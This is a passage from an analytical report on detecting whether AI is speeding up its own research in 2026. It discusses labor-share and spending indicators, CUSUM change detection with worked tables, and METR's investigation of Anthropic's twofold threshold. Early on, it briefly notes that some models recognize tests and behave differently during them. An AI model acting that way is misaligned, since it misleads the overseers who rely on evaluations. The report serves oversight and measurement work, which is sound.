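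High scores can also exaggerate how useful AI is. In one of its *Notes* from March 2026, METR reported that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI agents' code changes that had passed the automatic checks in a version of SWE-bench. METR adds that most tests of AI research have either no human score for comparison or only one, such as a person's result after eight or 40 hours. An agent may also solve textbook problems well but be unable to improve a leading laboratory's highly optimized algorithms. Some models can recognize a test and behave differently during it, so their results may not show how they would act in real work.

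### AI labor inside the company

Once researchers start using a model, the company's records show how much work they give it. Spending on AI labor is probably the fastest of these signals. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. Willison (2026) noticed that the median stayed around $150 until July, then climbed steeply. His best guess is that staff had gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, the rise in spending was a sign that researchers were using a new model before its public release.

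The same jump could come from higher prices. If a new model costs four times as much per word, spending quadruples even if researchers give it the same work. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing the computing power a company uses for its own AI agents with the amount it uses to serve customers. AI is probably doing more of the research if only internal use triples, but the company may simply have grown if both do.

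Computing's share of total research spending is easier to calculate but more ambiguous. A laboratory that spends $600 million on computing and $400 million on everything else has a share of 60%. If it spends another $600 million on a larger training run, the share rises to 75%, even though AI does no more of the research than before.

The most widely quoted indicator is the share of the work done by AI. To calculate it, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it. The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than 60 research tasks. The scale runs from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works with little or no human involvement). At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing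 large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises.

Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. The share doubled almost five times in those six months, but it can double less than twice more before it reaches 100%, so its growth has to slow down soon even if research speeds up. The share also depends heavily on how automation is defined. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise their assumptions once AI has "substantially automated" more than half of AI research. Anthropic was well short of that threshold in August if it means leading the work, but had already passed it if collaborating is enough, since more than 90% of its work was at level 3 or higher.

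When nearly all research is automated, small changes in the automated share can matter a lot. Under Amdahl's law, cutting the share of work people still do from 2% to 1% raises the maximum speedup from 50-fold to 100-fold. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the last task that still needs people could speed up progress dramatically but barely change the metrics. Epoch AI adds that future systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all. An indicator based on a list of human tasks would miss that progress.

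Counts of output are quick to collect but hard to translate into progress. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, the figure implies that coding agents made individual researchers more than twice as productive, which leaves a wide range for the gain, from two to eight times. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power.

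Records of how researchers spend their time might be more informative. Chan and colleagues propose software that sorts what is on a researcher's screen into activities, such as writing code, designing experiments or checking AI's work. A large shift from doing research to directing and reviewing AI would be strong evidence of automation. The software would miss thinking researchers do away from their desks, and they may object to the surveillance.

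Another useful indicator is how often people have to intervene. In the six months to July, more than half of the successful tasks at OpenAI that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. A falling rate would suggest that AI needs less help, but it could also mean that people have stopped looking closely.

Staffing changes later than most of these indicators. As AI takes over some tasks, the people who do the remaining ones become more valuable, so companies may keep hiring until shortly before full automation. According to Toner and colleagues, AI could sideline researchers in a fast acceleration before hiring and firing patterns changed.

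### Staff estimates of speed-up

Researchers see the effects of AI on their work before anyone outside does, and a company can survey them in a day. But people judge their own productivity poorly. They may overrate new tools, and may underestimate what AI adds once they are used to it. Toner and colleagues mention a study in which AI tools slowed software developers down in some cases.

METR examined one such survey in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had used the survey to support its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the questions were poorly framed, and the answer options were too coarse. METR had found in earlier research that it was difficult to get well-calibrated answers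 to similar questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

Coarse survey questions are a particular problem for early warning. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic survey that asked whether Claude Opus 4.5 could completely automate a junior researcher. An honest respondent would keep answering "no" as AI's share of that job rose from 10% to 90%. Sample size also matters, since one miscounted answer changes the result by five percentage points in a survey of 20 people but by half a point in a survey of 200.

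METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence that included its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. That absence was useful evidence because the model had been publicly available for some time. It would be much less reassuring for a model that only the company's staff had used. METR advised Anthropic to survey more people, change the survey's framing, offer finer answer options, and report other evidence that would give earlier warning.

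An experiment would measure AI's effect on research speed better than a survey. A company could let some researchers use AI for a set of tasks, make others work without it, and compare the results. But METR considers it very difficult to estimate the effect accurately this way. Skilled participants are expensive, and the results take time to collect. The experiment would also measure how much faster people do individual tasks, which may be quite different from how much faster the company makes progress.

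### Efficiency gains, model generations and capability indices

Algorithmic efficiency is closer to what overseers want to know because it measures the results of research rather than the work put into it. Some companies already track it, and Toner and colleagues rate measurements of research progress among the most valuable indicators and among the easiest to collect. Researchers can measure many improvements in small training runs, months before a large model includes them all.

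However, a small run may give the wrong result. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of two types of AI model in which the newer one was 6.3 times as efficient at one scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times more computing power. Measured efficiency can therefore rise just because a company has bought more chips. The measure also doesn't capture the best result researchers can achieve. They might reach a score of 50% with less and less computing power while the highest score stays at 75%.

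The time between model generations would show directly whether the loop is getting shorter, but each generation provides only one reading. Public release dates are a poor substitute for the dates when researchers start using a model, since companies may hold a model back for commercial or safety reasons. Toner and colleagues therefore suggest that companies disclose how far ahead their internal models are of their public ones. This gap could grow if a company wanted to keep its best research tool to itself. If it grew from one month to four, every indicator that depends on public releases would arrive three months later, even if outsiders tested each model as promptly as before.

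Anyone can calculate a capability index from public test results, without access to a company's internal records. But the index shows a change later than those records would, because the company must first release a model that the research produced. Capability indices also date a change of pace only roughly. Epoch AI dated a 90% acceleration in its own index to April 2024, and this may be the same change as a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon that October. If so, the two measures differ by six months on its date and by about a factor of two on its size.

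### Why faster progress does not prove feedback

Even perfect data on capabilities could not show that AI was speeding up its own development. Suppose a laboratory's algorithms used to become three times as efficient every year and now become nine times as efficient, so progress has doubled in speed on a logarithmic scale. Suppose also that research speed rises with the square root of effort. If the laboratory quadrupled its effort by hiring people and buying chips, that explains the entire acceleration. If it only doubled its effort, that explains a factor of about 1.4, and the remaining factor of 1.4 could come from AI, better ideas or luck.

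Even a speed-up that definitely comes from AI may happen only once. Suppose a new model makes research 1.2 times as fast as it would be without AI. If the next two models raise this to 1.44 and 1.73, each adds another 20% and the growth is compounding. If they raise it to 1.26 and 1.28, the gains are shrinking. The first model's speed-up is the same in both cases, so overseers would need to compare all three models. With six months between models, that means waiting a year after the first.

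Overseers would need to estimate the recursive reproduction number and the feedback delay to tell compounding growth from a single boost. Comparing researchers with and without the latest model would help them estimate the recursive gain. Records of when an improvement enters use and when it first affects a later model would show the delay and help overseers estimate the surviving share. A company could measure how quickly progress gets harder by tracking how much labor and computing power each further doubling of efficiency requires.

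Most published figures show only that AI is doing more of the work in AI research. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, finds empirical support for rapid progress toward full automation, but says much less is understood about how far automation will accelerate AI capabilities.

Toner and colleagues doubt that more data would settle the matter. They describe several ways automation could unfold, all compatible with a rising share of AI labor today. It could compound into an explosion, or fizzle out because each further improvement takes too much effort. Progress could depend on a few tasks that AI can't do. Or people could keep finding new kinds of work that only they can do, and so remain essential however much AI takes over.

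People who expect fast AI progress and people who expect slow progress can both explain away unwelcome evidence. When AI models struggle to use a mouse and keyboard, skeptics blame a lack of general intelligence, while people who expect fast progress blame poor software tools that someone will soon fix. When AI takes over more research tasks, some people expect this to speed up the automation of the rest. Skeptics reply that those were the easy tasks, and that AI is simply reaching the hard ones sooner.

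This warning is most convincing for a single observation. Someone who expects a plateau can explain one year of acceleration as the last of the easy gains, but would have more trouble explaining a third year of acceleration with constant staff and computing power. The workshop's participants still wanted better data. It would be useful to know whether researchers keep taking on new kinds of tasks as AI takes over the old ones, since that would suggest people will remain necessary for longer.

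The most informative data are often the hardest to get. When METR assessed the acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Toner and colleagues describe voluntary disclosure as patchy and note that companies may choose figures that attract investors. Chan and colleagues say companies might instead understate automation because they fear government intervention. They suggest that outside organizations check the companies' results, or collect some of the data themselves by running the staff surveys.

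## How long it takes to confirm an acceleration

Even the earliest indicators are noisy. A new model may score unusually well because its developer spent more on training it or because the tests suit it, so one high score is weak evidence of a faster trend. To confirm an acceleration, analysts have to wait for enough results to distinguish a change in slope from chance, without knowing when the change began or whether there was one. Statisticians call this change detection. Much of the theory comes from quality control in factories, where the aim is to detect quickly that a machine has drifted out of adjustment without stopping production for every odd part.

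### The CUSUM test

The standard method is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954. It adds up deviations from the old trend, because one large deviation may be chance but several moderate ones in the same direction probably aren't. Analysts could apply it to a capability index.

1. Subtract the score that the old trend predicts from the new model's actual score. The difference, x, is the model's lead over the trend.
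2. Subtract a fixed allowance, k, so that small leads don't accumulate.
3. Add the result to a running total, S. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise the alarm if the total exceeds a threshold, h.

In symbols, the total after the nth model is

S(n) = max(0, S(n−1) + x(n) − k).

Without the reset, a few years of slightly disappointing models would build up a deficit, and a real acceleration would have to cancel it before anyone noticed.

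In the general form of the test, each result adds to a running total the logarithm of how many times likelier that result would be after the change than before. If the noise is normally distributed and the change raises every score by the same amount, this is equivalent to subtracting half that amount from each lead. Lecture notes from Linköping University (2005) therefore recommend an allowance of half the expected change. They also recommend starting with a high threshold and lowering it until the number of false alarms or the delay is acceptable.

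The table below uses invented scores for one model every two months, with random errors of about 3 points. The allowance is 1.5 and the threshold is 9. Just after the third model, progress speeds up from 14 points a year to 26.6, so the true lead grows by 2.1 points with each new model.

| Model | Months since speed-up | True lead | Measured lead | Lead minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
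| 1 | – | 0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | – | 0 | −3.0 | −4.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.1 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| 7 | 8 | 8.4 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 15.0 |

The seventh model triggers the alarm, eight months after the speed-up. At month six, someone comparing only the latest two results would have seen the lead shrink from 6 points to 4 and might have dismissed the fifth model as a fluke, but the running total was still rising.

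A threshold of 6 would have raised the alarm two months earlier but would also cause more false alarms. Statisticians measure how often a test raises false alarms by its average run length, the average time until it raises an alarm when nothing has changed. The next table lists the average run length for several thresholds, calculated with a standard approximation, along with the detection delay if the random errors were zero.

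| Threshold (points) | Average time to a false alarm | Delay after the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 years | 4 months |
| 6 | 6.5 years | 6 months |
| 9 | 20 years | 8 months |
| 18 | 430 years | 10 months |

In 1971 Gary Lorden stated this trade-off as the precise problem of minimizing the worst-case average delay while keeping the average time to a false alarm at or above a set minimum. TU Berlin's *CUSUM and Change Detection* credits Lorden and George Moustakides, who extended the result in 1986, with showing that CUSUM is the best test by this standard. For a lasting shift in the average, the delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, so making false alarms much rarer adds relatively little delay.

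But *Average run length to false alarm* notes that these proofs apply when the statistician fully knows how the data behave before and after the change, and nobody knows that about AI progress. A false alarm every 430 years means only that random errors would almost never trigger the test. An unusually large training run or a new set of benchmarks could still trigger it next month.

### A worked confirmation time

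CUSUM detects that scores have left the old trend, but it can't confirm that they are now rising faster, because a single jump of eight points followed by growth at the old rate would also trigger it. Analysts can confirm a faster trend by estimating the new slope from the later scores alone, which removes the effect of any jump, and comparing it with the old slope.

Suppose the old slope is known to be 14 points a year, as on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the new slope is larger by a factor of 1.9, METR's central estimate for Anthropic. The change in slope, δ, is then 12.6 points a year. Assume that each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation σ of 3 points, and that a new model arrives every Δ months.

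The variance of a fitted slope is σ² divided by the sum of the squared distances between the measurement dates and their average. For n evenly spaced models this sum is Δ²n(n² − 1)/12. If T = nΔ is the time covered, the sum is close to T³/(12Δ), so the standard error of the slope is approximately

√(12σ²Δ / T³).

The change in slope equals z standard errors when

T = (12z²σ²Δ / δ²)^(1/3).

With z = 2 and a model every two months (a sixth of a year), the expression in brackets is 0.45, so T, its cube root, is 0.77 years, or about nine months. With a model every month, T is about seven months. The approximation is slightly off for so few models, but the exact sum gives much the same answer, five models in the first case and eight in the second.

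Nine months is optimistic. By then, the expected estimate is two standard errors above the old slope, but random errors will push the actual estimate below that threshold half the time. Analysts need about 13 months for a 90% chance of exceeding it. Assuming that the new trend starts exactly where the old one ended would reduce the nine months to six, but analysts might then mistake a single jump for faster growth.

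Larger accelerations are quicker to confirm, though more extra progress has accumulated by then.

| New pace relative to old | Model every two months | Model every month | Lead over the old trend at confirmation, with a model every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 19 months | 15 months | 7 points |
| 1.9 times | 9 months | 7 months | 10 points |
| 4 times | 4 months | 3 months | 14 points |

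Measuring more often helps less than one might expect, because T depends on the cube root of the interval between measurements. Going from one model every two months to one measurement every week, nearly nine times as many, only cuts T from nine months to four and a half. Halving the noise reduces T by 37%, as much as measuring four times as often. An indicator that responds three months earlier with the same precision saves the full three months. Extra measurements help only if their errors are independent, and repeated tests with the same benchmarks share many errors.

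The assumed spacing is realistic, but the assumed noise may be too high. Epoch AI lists 13 record-setting models between September 2024 and June 2026, one every 53 days on average. The 90% intervals for the latest models extend about 3 points either way, which implies a standard error of just under 2. A straight line fitted to all 13 scores is off by only about 1.2 points. With that little noise, T falls to five months, but the conclusion would then depend on three models. The records also look smoother than AI progress in general, because the list leaves out models that fall short of the record.

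An earlier acceleration provides a rough check of the formula. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. With 3 points of noise and a new model every two months, the formula gives 14 months to confirm such a change. The analysis that dated the change includes Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, so it came at least 19 months after the change.

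Nine months is also long compared with the margin. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles about 2.6 times before anyone confirms the acceleration. With a margin of three doublings, overseers would have about six weeks left to report the finding, decide and act.

### Models that outsiders have not yet seen

The worked example measures the delay from when faster progress first appears in the scores, but outsiders see those scores only after a company releases the models. Epidemiologists also receive reports of recent cases late, and they correct for this by nowcasting, which means estimating the present situation from incomplete reports.

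Suppose a health agency's past records show that it normally has 90% of reports two weeks after people fall ill and only 40% after one week. It now has reports of 180 people who fell ill two weeks ago and 100 who fell ill last week. Dividing by those shares gives 200 cases and then 250, so the outbreak is growing even though the reported numbers fell. The correction is least certain for the latest week, and it becomes inaccurate if laboratories suddenly start reporting faster or slower.

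In AI, the missing reports are models that companies use internally but haven't released. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and otherwise kept the same pace. Adding the unreleased models makes that argument untenable and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Outsiders can't make this correction. Health agencies can learn how long reports take because they eventually receive most of the late ones, with the date each patient fell ill. But AI companies don't usually publish the date their researchers began using a model, and some models are never released.

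A changing gap between internal use and release distorts the slope of public progress, while a constant gap only delays the evidence. If internal progress runs at 26.6 points a year while the gap grows from one month to four over a year, that year's public releases contain only nine months of progress. The public slope is then about 20 points a year, and a 1.9-fold speed-up looks like a 1.4-fold one. A company that shortened its gap from four months to one would appear to speed up even if its progress was steady, because 15 months of progress would appear in 12.

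### Attempts to judge from a few months of data

In the first half of 2026, several people tried to tell from very recent results whether AI progress was accelerating. They disagreed mostly about which data to use and how to divide them, and rarely about the arithmetic.

Whether time horizons seem to be accelerating can depend on how reliably a model has to succeed. In 2025, METR suggested that horizons might have been doubling faster since 2024, but the evidence came from only six models. In early 2026 an online post, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, took METR's updated figures as confirmation, with horizons doubling every three to four months. Commenters replied that the horizon for 80% success had risen quickly while companies scaled up reinforcement learning, then returned to its earlier slope, and that Claude Opus 4.6 fit this slower trend. The post itself predicted that growth would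 slow once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing power.

Another choice was when the new trend began. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April, it fitted separate lines to its models' scores before and after a chosen model. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of that analysis, gives the result for three starting points.

| New trend starts at | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
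|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview. If each score has an error of 3 points, a slope calculated from just these two models has a standard error of about 25 points a year. Two standard errors either side of the new slope of 67.4 gives a range from about 16 to 118, which nearly includes the old slope. The actual error may have been larger, since few of Anthropic's benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well. Choosing the starting point after seeing the jump also exaggerates the change.

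*Over eight months of progress in two* estimated a time horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview and calculated that if the faster pace continued, with the horizon doubling every month, it would pass 11,000 hours by the end of 2026. Its author thought this was unlikely and that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier. Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend. In November, METR still put the best public models at no more than 27 hours. Its tasks were harder by then, but monthly doubling clearly didn't happen.

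Todd reported in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview represented six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own index, but was on trend according to outside estimates of its score on Epoch AI's public index. A commenter pointed out that those estimates only rescaled Anthropic's data, so they were hardly independent evidence.

Todd concluded that it was too early to tell and considered four explanations. First, Mythos Preview might be a fluke, or Anthropic catching up with its competitors. Second, Anthropic might have increased its training compute by an amount it couldn't repeat. Third, AI might have learned general skills that make further progress on long tasks easier. Fourth, AI might already be making Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd found the first two most plausible, partly because AI didn't seem to have made researchers productive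 enough to support the fourth. Todd estimated that even Mythos Preview would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, and Anthropic's researchers had only weaker models to help them build it.

Todd also looked at revenue, which is harder to manipulate than a benchmark score. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the total grows faster as the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of it. If one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, though neither company's growth has accelerated. The same can happen to any index that combines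 several laboratories.

Epoch AI made a more systematic attempt in April. Its researchers fitted eight types of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, to four measures of capability. They fitted each curve to the earlier data only, compared its predictions with the next six months of results, then added one more result and repeated this. The method guards against curves that match the past well but predict badly. Three of the measures had accelerated since 2023, but several curves predicted them about equally well, so the researchers couldn't determine the growth rate. The fourth showed no acceleration, but the test might have missed one because there was only a year of data from before reasoning models.

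Indices can agree because they share a measurement flaw. Lewis suggests that this may explain the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and METR's time horizon, since developers train models with such benchmarks in mind. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) avoids this problem by counting discoveries outside the laboratories. By August, reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had disclosed 39 since January, compared with six in all of 2025. Mathematics had probably accelerated too. But seven public records of algorithmic progress, the category closest to AI research, showed no clear change.

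Both results are ambiguous. People were spending far more on searching for vulnerabilities, and more searching finds more of them. Known attacks using such vulnerabilities had increased much less. Companies may also be keeping their best algorithms secret, so the flat public record doesn't rule out rapid progress inside the companies.

One of the April estimates, which started the new trend at Opus 4.5, gave a speed-up of 1.86, close to the 1.9 that METR arrived at seven months later. In April, nobody could have known that 1.86 was the right figure and 4.28 the wrong one. Anthropic also attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research, so even correctly detecting the faster pace would not have shown that AI was the cause.

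### False alarms without past runaways

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what people do in response. If each alarm led to a three-month pause in research, false alarms alone would halt research about 12% of the time with a threshold of 3 points in the CUSUM example, and just over 1% of the time with a threshold of 9. If the response is only an extra round of testing, the lower threshold may be worth using because the alarm would come four months earlier. Overseers could use several thresholds, with inexpensive measures at the lowest and a pause only at the highest. Frequent false alarms may also lead companies and governments to stop taking alarms seriously.

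An alarm is also hard to interpret without knowing how common runaways are. Suppose a yearly test catches 80% of them and gives a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. If runaways begin in one year out of five, 80% of alarms are real, but if they begin in one year out of fifty, only about 25% are. Health agencies can estimate how often outbreaks occur from decades of influenza seasons, but nobody has a record of past AI runaways.

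Analysts can at least test their methods on simulated runaways and measure how often they raise the alarm in time, but the results depend on the simulation, and a real runaway might begin differently. Even the rate of false alarms is difficult to check. The ECI has followed its current trend for only two years, which is too short to distinguish a threshold that gives a false alarm every 20 years from one that gives a false alarm every five years, because both would usually give none in that time.

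### Whether there can be an agreed warning sign

Some people doubt that better statistics would lead to action. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, starts from a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concludes that people hesitate mainly because they fear looking foolish. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm is, but when an alarm sounds, everyone knows that everyone else has been warned too, so people can leave without embarrassment.

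Yudkowsky expects signs of approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) but never an undeniable warning, because people can always explain a sign away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned something about AI, but also that chess was easier to automate than they had thought. If people could watch a thousand Earths, they might find that a certain achievement reliably comes ten years before AGI, but they have only one to observe. People developing a technology may also misjudge how close it is. In 1901, two years before he and his brother achieved powered flight, Wilbur Wright said it was fifty years away.

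This argument concerns the arrival of general intelligence and applies only partly to acceleration, because people can measure the pace of progress repeatedly, whereas a victory at chess happens once. But events in the spring of 2026 support Yudkowsky's point about interpretation, because people could reasonably attribute the same jump to luck, computing power, human ideas or AI.

Grace (2021) replied that the idea of a single alarm is misleading. As *Beyond fire alarms* summarizes her argument, evidence accumulates, discussion intensifies, and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking up early, so society can respond without one decisive event. This is plausible for a danger that develops over decades, but a gradual shift of opinion may take too long when progress doubles every few months.

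*Security mindset* accepts that there may be no natural alarm and asks which useful ones people could create with current knowledge. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observed that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practiced since childhood, which suggests choosing a somewhat arbitrary sign in advance and rehearsing the response. But companies would have a much stronger reason to dispute this alarm, because pausing a research program costs far more than leaving a building.

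Anthropic's experience shows that people can still disagree about whether a written threshold has been crossed. The company defined "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the earlier pace. Mowshowitz gives METR's estimate as roughly double, with a range of about 1.3 to 3, so the threshold lies well inside the range of uncertainty. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR itself said only that it was plausible that the company had crossed its early warning threshold.

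Settling such a dispute with more data would be slow. Under the assumptions of the worked example, it takes about 14 months to distinguish a true speed-up of 2.5 from one of 2. A threshold therefore needs to specify who bears the burden of proof. If overseers must show that the pace of progress has more than doubled, METR's range is not enough to trigger the alarm, but if the company must show that the pace hasn't more than doubled, the alarm has already been triggered.

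## What measurements of acceleration found in 2026

The disagreement over Anthropic's threshold goes back to one METR investigation. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out whether the company was improving its models faster than before and, if so, how much of the speed-up came from AI. They published the results on November 5, with a review of the company's own assessment.

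### The investigation at Anthropic

METR's work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It accepted no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for analyzing the data.

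The team also saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released, and the date when most employees could start using each one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, considers these dates among the most useful facts in the assessment because they put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. Outsiders who want to correct for missing models don't have this information. But METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it couldn't rerun the tests, though it could question how Anthropic interpreted the scores.

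Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended on it, as many did. The redacted material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Several of these would show a speed-up earlier than finished models do, so the published case relies largely on a lagging indicator, even though METR saw better ones.

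Bot Mutiny lists two other limitations. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had also discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

### The estimate of 1.9

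Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, whose results a computer or another model can grade. Progress on less clearly defined work may have been slower.

The main public evidence of acceleration comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's main analysis, scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the earlier rate was about 15 points a year, as in Anthropic's April analysis, the new rate is about 29.

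The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index, which matter more. With other reasonable choices, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that the estimate is sensitive to the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

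Task difficulty matters because a model's capability is inferred from the share of tasks it solves. On the logistic curve that such indices commonly use, a rise from 90% to 95% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 68%. This exaggerates the progress of the newest models if the last few tasks are only slightly harder than the others, and understates it if they are much harder. The problem gets worse as scores approach 100%, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

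When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the recent rise is not real. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's pace. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, so that even a return to normal would look like a speed-up.

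METR's overall judgment of "around twice" also draws on the redacted evidence, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Readers with only the public evidence can be fairly confident that Anthropic's scores are rising faster than before but have little basis for choosing between 1.4 and 1.9.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It judged that other factors unrelated to AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace is 1.9 times the old rate, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate. AI therefore makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

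The 80% is a subjective guess, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) counts two researchers who mention hiring among the 11 quoted. One researcher favored a factor other than AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

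In informal emoji polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but it bears on the dispute over how much researchers' productivity has to rise before overall progress doubles. Redwood Research estimated around fivefold, while Anthropic's reasoning implied roughly fortyfold. If staff are anywhere near 12 times faster and AI has nearly doubled the company's pace, fortyfold is too high. If staff overestimate their speed as much as people often do, the results fit Redwood's figure better.

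So far, AI has mainly helped people do research. METR understands that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". The measured acceleration therefore happened with people still involved. METR had earlier criticized Anthropic's risk argument for missing the possibility that acceleration could happen this way.

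### Anthropic's report and its twofold threshold

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security professionals, describes the 186-page report that Anthropic published on August 14, covering February to July. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated R&D as "low", but with less confidence than before, because its best tests had become saturated. The news site SiliconANGLE reports that the company concluded it had not yet reached its threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress.

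Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the report that Anthropic showed to METR gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

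No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and Chan and Huamani quote METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Anthropic's sentence accurately described its central estimate. But someone who read only that sentence could have thought the factor was 1.2, and would have had no reason to expect the threshold to matter soon.

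In its companion review of November 5, METR went further and said it was plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the early warning threshold. A month after that July date, Anthropic had told the public that the threshold had not been crossed. In the week of METR's review, Anthropic told investors in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

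Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks that Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report. The threshold comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, and as she summarizes the July 2026 version, it has two parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI R&D.
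- This is plausibly attributable to AI automating AI R&D, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

"Observes or expects" means that a forecast can be enough, so Anthropic needn't wait for the finished models. A company that tells investors it may imminently cross the threshold is close to expecting it. "Plausibly attributable" is also easy to satisfy. METR's guess of 80% would be enough, even with its large uncertainty.

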